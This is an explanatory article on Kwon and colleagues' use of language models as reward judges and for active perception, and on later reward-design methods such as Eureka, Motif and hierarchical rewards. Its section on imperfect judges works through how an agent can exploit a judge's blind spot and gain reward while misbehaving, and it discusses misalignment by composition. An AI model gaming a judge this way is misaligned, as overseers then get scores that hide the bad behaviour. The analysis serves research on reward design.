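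The main weakness is that the simulated expert had learned from good data that the competing methods never saw, so the comparison doesn't separate the possible benefit of better data from that of asking at the right moments. The same qualification applies to an extra result, in which Alice and Bob learned to negotiate from a random starting point with no dataset, because the expert had still learned from the full dataset. Kwon and colleagues estimated that a human annotation would take less than a minute, and that 50 crowdworkers could supply 500 in ten minutes, but they left human annotation for future work.

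### The Lego car on the desk

Suppose a robot has to tidy a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car on it. Most people would leave the car alone, but a robot that takes it for a loose toy might pull it apart and put the pieces away. In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to settle such cases without asking the owner. Kwon's homepage lists the paper under its original title, "Toward Grounded Social Reasoning".

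A language model can often work out what to do with a Lego car once it has a description. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text and answers in text, can supply one. But the VLM may leave out the detail that matters, and if a bag hides half the car, no VLM can describe the hidden half. The robot therefore needs active perception, which means moving its camera to get the information it lacks. The procedure runs as follows:

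1. The system starts with a photo of the desk and a list of the objects on it.
2. The language model reasons about how one should treat each object and writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether the car is made of Lego.
3. It chooses the most useful camera angle from front, back, left, right and top, and the robot takes a close-up.
4. The VLM answers the question from the close-up, and the system adds the answer to its notes.
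5. After one or more rounds of questions, the language model picks an action for each object.

To test this, the researchers built MessySurfaces, a set of photos of 308 objects on 70 real desks, counters and tables. Each object comes with five close-ups and five possible actions. For a cup, these include leaving it alone, washing it and throwing it away because of a crack. Five people chose the best action for each object, and the majority choice counted as correct. The researchers used GPT-4 as the language model and InstructBLIP as the vision-language model (VLM). In a separate condition, they replaced the VLM's answers with human ones to show how well the method could work with a near-perfect VLM.

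A smaller test used a robot arm and 11 objects. The table shows the method's average gain in accuracy over each baseline after five rounds, combining results obtained with the VLM and with human answers.

| Baseline | Gain on MessySurfaces | Gain in the robot test |
|---|---|---|
| No questions, only the list of objects | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Questions answered from the original photo | 6% | 18% |
| Factual questions, such as the colour of a cup | 5% | 13.5% |
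| Average | 12.9% | 15% |

The paper's abstract presents the two averages as its main results. On MessySurfaces, most of the average gain comes from the comparison with a system that asked no questions, the only comparison that was statistically significant. The gain from taking close-ups, the paper's central idea, was 6% and could be due to chance. In the robot test, the 18% gain amounts to about two objects.

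Other measurements help explain the modest gain. Close-ups from the angles that the language model chose made 35.5% more questions answerable to a human viewer than the original photo did. But the VLM's accuracy rose only from 52% with the original photo to 56% with the chosen close-up, and always using the front view worked just as well. The VLM was probably what limited the gain in 2023, so a current one should benefit more from the same photos.

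Some of the system's limits would remain even with a better VLM. The robot could move its camera but couldn't open a box or lift a bag out of the way. The researchers also specified the objects' positions by hand and programmed the individual movements.

Common sense was not always enough to predict the majority answer. The five annotators agreed with one another only 67% of the time, and even a person who could see every photo often missed the majority answer. Kwon and colleagues took nine questions that this person and the system had got wrong in the same way, and asked a participant whether a missing preference could explain each error. The participant thought so in eight cases and stated the preference. The researchers used one of these cases to adjust the prompt. With the preference added, the system answered six of the other seven correctly, or 86%.

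Some of these preferences nearly state the answer. For a cup that should stay where it was, the preference was to leave cups that don't look dirty. The preferences also conflict with each other. The correct answer for a game controller implied that some dust is acceptable, while the one for a keyboard implied that no dirt is. The answers were chosen by majority vote for each object, so together they may not reflect any one person's wishes.

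### What a written objective leaves out

In the desk experiment, the instruction to clean the surface stays the same, but new information about an object can change the right action from putting the toy car away to leaving it on display. A reward from a language model also depends on such information. If the parser describes the object only as "toy car", the language model can't penalise a robot for taking apart somebody's finished Lego car. Active perception could supply the missing detail before the language model assigns a reward.

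A model of the person also affects what a machine infers from people's behaviour. Suppose a robot watches someone choose the stable tower, worth a certain 20 points, and tries to infer how much that person values the unstable one. If it assumes that people maximise expected reward, it will conclude that a successful unstable tower is worth less than 100 points to them, since a 20% chance of 100 points is worth 20 on average. It was actually worth 105, and the person may have disliked the risk. Many methods that learn rewards from people use the noisily rational model, so they can misjudge a person's goals in this way even when they observe the choices correctly.

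## Later research on rewards from language, and what remains of the specification problem

A language model that judges every episode has to run throughout training. By the end of 2023, other researchers had tried two alternatives. In one, a language model writes the reward function as a program. In the other, it compares pairs of situations, and a smaller network learns a reward from the comparisons.

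### The paper's place in the field

*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 24 studies, calls the paper by Kwon and colleagues the first to use a large language model to design an RL agent's reward. Earlier researchers had used language in rewards by training models to predict whether an agent's actions matched a written description, then adding the predictions to the reward. Those models had to learn the link between words and behaviour from task data, whereas Kwon and colleagues used a general model without further training and put the objective in the prompt.

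The claim to be first also depends on which studies are counted. The survey separates studies in which a language model helps to train another agent from those that use RL to improve the language model itself. In December 2022, Anthropic had published Constitutional AI, a method for training a chatbot in which a language model compares answers against written principles. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach as mixing preference labels from a language model and from people. Constitutional AI and Kwon's method both turn a written statement of what someone wants into a training signal, but Constitutional AI gave one assistant one set of principles, while Kwon wanted each user to be able to state a different objective. Kwon and colleagues don't cite Constitutional AI, so the two ideas probably developed in parallel.

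The paper's influence is hard to establish, because a citation often shows only that somebody knew of it. Its influence is clearest where later researchers name something in Kwon's method and explain why they changed it.

### Rewards written as code

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, are the most explicit. Their group, which included Sadigh, objected that judging episodes takes a large number of queries during training. They had GPT-4 set the parameters of a reward function instead, which takes only a few queries per instruction. The reward has the form

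R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)).

Each term rᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target ψᵢ, nᵢ turns that difference into a non-negative penalty, and wᵢ weights the penalty. For body height h, for example, the term is h − ψ, where ψ is the desired height. GPT-4 first expands the user's request into a description of the motion, then writes code that sets the targets and weights. A controller continually replans the robot's movements to maximise the reward, so the user can watch the robot and correct it in words. With four instructions, the researchers got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

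The system handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for one that combined ready-made skills. Without the intermediate description, the code for opening a drawer often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the robot's hand to the handle. Engineers still had to define the available reward terms by hand, as with linear rewards.

Other systems have the language model write the whole reward function. In *Text2Reward* (2023), policies trained on generated reward code did about as well as or better than those trained on expert-written code in 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) added a search, in which GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes 16 candidate rewards. The system trains an agent on each candidate that runs, scores the agents, and gives GPT-4 the best candidate with a summary of how the values of its parts changed during training.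 GPT-4 then writes 16 more. Five separate runs of five rounds each produce 400 candidates per task.

The paper's abstract reports that Eureka outperformed expert rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. In the detailed results, it matched or exceeded them on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in another. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the total, so the abstract's figure seems to include ties. The result is still strong, since the experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks.

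Ma and colleagues list Kwon's paper among recent methods, most of which, they say, output only numbers that nobody can interpret. When a reward is written as a program, a person can see that it has, for instance, one term for rotation and another for distance, but still can't tell from the terms what an agent will do to maximise them. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that correlated negatively performed much better than the human ones. An expert reading those few programs might well have rejected them.

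Eureka's search also depends on a score that somebody must supply to rank the trained agents. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, call this a serious limitation. Their system uses language models to derive both the reward and the score from a description of the task, and they report results comparable to or better than Eureka's. They found that the average candidate reward failed, so the method needs several runs to find a good one. Automating the score saves work but removes an independent check, because a bad reward will pass if the model misinterprets the task in the same way when it writes the reward and the score.

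### Rewards learned from a model's preferences

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used Llama 2, an open language model, to compare situations in NetHack, a difficult dungeon exploration game. The game sometimes displays a short message, such as a report that the player has killed a monster. Llama 2 read pairs of these messages and chose the better one or neither. The researchers then trained a small network to score the messages so that the scores predict Llama 2's choices. The prediction uses the same formula as the noisily rational model of people, with two options and θ = 1.

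If the reward network scores one message a point higher than another, the predicted chance that Llama 2 would choose the higher-scoring message is about 73%. Once the network has been trained on Llama 2's choices, the agent can train without further queries to the language model. A person can read the message pairs and Llama 2's choices, but the reward is a neural network, which can't be read in the same way.

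The agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. An agent trained on both this reward and the game's own reward found a character deep in the dungeon about 30% of the time, a task on which nobody had reported meaningful progress without human demonstrations. The reward also depended on choices by the researchers, who removed low values and made repeated messages count for less, partly to stop the agent from fixating on one object.

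Wang and colleagues credit Kwon's group with showing that large pre-trained models can generate rewards in text-based tasks, and they extend the idea to images. Folding a cloth, for example, is hard to describe in words because so many points on it move. Their system gives a vision-language model (VLM) two images and the written goal, has it choose the image closer to the goal, and trains a reward network on these choices. They used comparisons because raw scores from such models can be noisy and inconsistent. The method beat earlier ones on seven simulated tasks, but it requires tasks where an image shows how well the agent has done. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the agent directly on the VLM's preferences, so there is no separate reward to inspect.

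The table compares one example of each approach. The tasks differ too much for the results to rank the methods.

| Approach | Use of the language model | What a person can inspect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging episodes (Kwon and colleagues) | One query per episode, or saved answers in simple games | The prompt and each verdict | Accuracy of 0.80 in negotiation, against 0.84 with the true reward |
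| Writing code (Ma and colleagues) | 400 candidate programs per task, plus training runs to test them | The program | Matched or beat expert rewards on 24 of 29 tasks |
| Comparing situations (Klissarov and colleagues) | A set of comparisons made before training | The comparisons, but not easily the learned reward | About 30% success on the hardest NetHack task |

### Instructions about order

People often care about the order in which an agent does things. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated rescue agent that had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another. An ordinary reward r(s, a) can't express this rule if the state doesn't record what the agent delivered last, because the same state can then call for different choices. When the researchers asked a language model to write an ordinary reward for the rule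 anyway, the generated code sometimes referred to variables that did not exist.

Their solution uses two rewards. The high-level one, r(o⁻, s, o), scores the choice of the next subtask o given the previous subtask o⁻. The low-level one, r(s, o, a), scores how the agent carries out the current subtask. In the rescue task, 69% of the agents trained this way achieved the best possible score on both levels, compared with 12.5% of those trained on a single generated reward. In a cooking task with a preferred chopping order, the figures were 93% and 10%. These percentages exclude agents that failed the basic task, and the samples are small enough that the 10% represents one agent.

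Thirty people also rated videos of the agents on the 1-to-5 scale from Kwon's pilot. The cooking agents averaged 4.47 with two rewards and 1.70 with one. The comparison gives the new method a slight advantage, because its prompts separated the user's wishes into what to do and how to do it, while the single-reward prompt combined them. A person made that separation, and it may account for some of the gain.

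Kwon's judge has an advantage here because it can read a whole episode. A rule such as "never repeat a proposal" also depends on history, which the transcript contains. But the agent gets only one number, at the end of the episode, and has to learn which of its actions led to it.

### Judges and rubrics for language models

Developers also use language-model judges to train other language models. The judge reads a question and an answer and grades the answer, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives five points for mentioning warning signs, three for a correct dose and two for plain wording. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10, and a reviewer can see at once that it lacked a correct dose.

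A rubric gives more information than a single yes or no, and its narrow questions are usually easier to judge than an answer's overall quality. But the score is a weighted sum of features, so somebody has to decide, for example, that mentioning warning signs is worth more than mentioning the dose. If no criterion covers drug interactions, even a perfect judge will give full marks to an answer that meets every criterion but misses a dangerous interaction.

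### When an imperfect judge is good enough

A judge doesn't have to be right every time to train a good agent. Suppose it approves bad episodes at a rate a and rejects good ones at a rate b. If a share R of an agent's episodes is truly good, the agent's expected reward is

(1 − b)R + a(1 − R) = a + (1 − a − b)R.

As long as a + b is less than 1, the average reward rises with R, so the better agent still gets the higher reward. With a = b = 0.1, an agent that behaves well 90% of the time earns 0.82 on average, and one that does so half the time earns 0.50. With a = b = 0.4, they earn 0.58 and 0.50. The order is the same, but the gap is a quarter of the size, so the agent needs many more episodes to learn.

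The formula also explains why Kwon's classifier failed to train a versatile negotiator even though its labels were fairly accurate. The classifier nearly always predicted "no", so a was close to 0 and b was close to 1. This makes 1 − a − b very small, so good and bad agents receive almost the same reward.

All of this assumes that the error rates are the same for every kind of behaviour. Suppose instead that the judge still has a = b = 0.1, except that it approves one rare kind of bad behaviour 95% of the time. If that behaviour makes up 1% of episodes at first, the judge's overall accuracy is 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 89%. A test on 50 random episodes would miss the behaviour about 60% of the time. But this behaviour earns an average reward of 0.95, while good behaviour earns 0.90, so an agent that discovers it gets the most reward by doing only that. If it does, the average reward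 rises to 0.95 and the judge's accuracy falls to 5%.

Real judges are likely to have such weak spots. Kwon and colleagues ran GPT-3 at temperature 0, so a mistake about one transcript should recur whenever the agent produces that transcript, and would not average out like random noise. Their test with GPT-2, in which agent accuracy fell much further than labelling accuracy, is consistent with this.

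One precaution is to keep labelling the agent's behaviour as it trains, which helps a learned reward to cover new behaviour. Wang and colleagues collect new comparisons throughout training, whereas Klissarov and colleagues fix their reward beforehand. New labels can't correct a mistake that the labelling model makes repeatedly, so somebody also has to check its labels against another source, ideally a person.

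### How much language solves

The best argument for specifying rewards in language is that people often know what matters but not how to turn it into a formula. Eureka provides some evidence for this. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human-written reward, the resulting reward beat both the human one and Eureka's usual one on every task they tried, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers generally know which variables are relevant but are less skilled at combining them. A language model can combine them and also supply common sense that nobody thought to write down, such as that a key is worth picking up if there may be a locked door.

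Descriptions still leave things out. Yu and colleagues note that "walk gracefully" is hard to describe more exactly, and suggest that users could show a video instead. In a 2025 survey, *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues warn that language-based rewards can be overly sensitive to the prompt and omit critical details.

A clear instruction can also produce a faulty reward. Qian and colleagues had a simulated kitchen agent carry apples and eggs to a sink, and asked it to keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. The single generated reward penalised being near the stool only at the moment of picking up or putting down an object, so the agent had no reason to avoid it on the way. On the researchers' own measure of how well the instruction was followed, these agents averaged −35.2, worse than the −23.4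 scored by agents that had never received it.

The reward function had only the state as input, and it is hard to tell from the state alone whether an agent is on its way to an egg, so the user's sentence was not at fault. With separate rewards for each level, the score improved to −3.8. This is good evidence that a better reward structure can prevent some misreadings, but the researchers could see the improvement only because they had written the correct reward by hand, and an ordinary user wouldn't have that reward to compare against.

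A sensible reward can have bad effects when combined with another. Klissarov and colleagues found that Motif's reward typically produced more human-like play, but that an agent trained on both Motif's reward and a task's own reward could end up misaligned with the task. They call this problem "misalignment by composition". It matters for any system that adds a user's wishes to an existing objective, as most practical systems would.

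More capable models should reduce plain mistakes. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, Eureka's results got worse, though they still matched or exceeded the human level on most of the nine tasks in one collection. But a better model can't recover a preference that the user never expressed. The most direct remedy for that is to let people see the behaviour and respond to it. Ma and colleagues tried this with a simulated humanoid learning to run. A person watched it and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward. Of 20 people who then compared videos, a large majority preferred the new runner to the one with Eureka's best automatic reward, even though the new runner was a bit slower. Its gait was safer and more stable, which the numerical score had not captured.

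This kind of check works well when a short video shows everything that matters. It is much harder when an agent negotiates hundreds of contracts, because a user would have to read many transcripts to notice that the agent had been stubborn with the wrong people. Reading them all would take the kind of human effort that Kwon set out to reduce.
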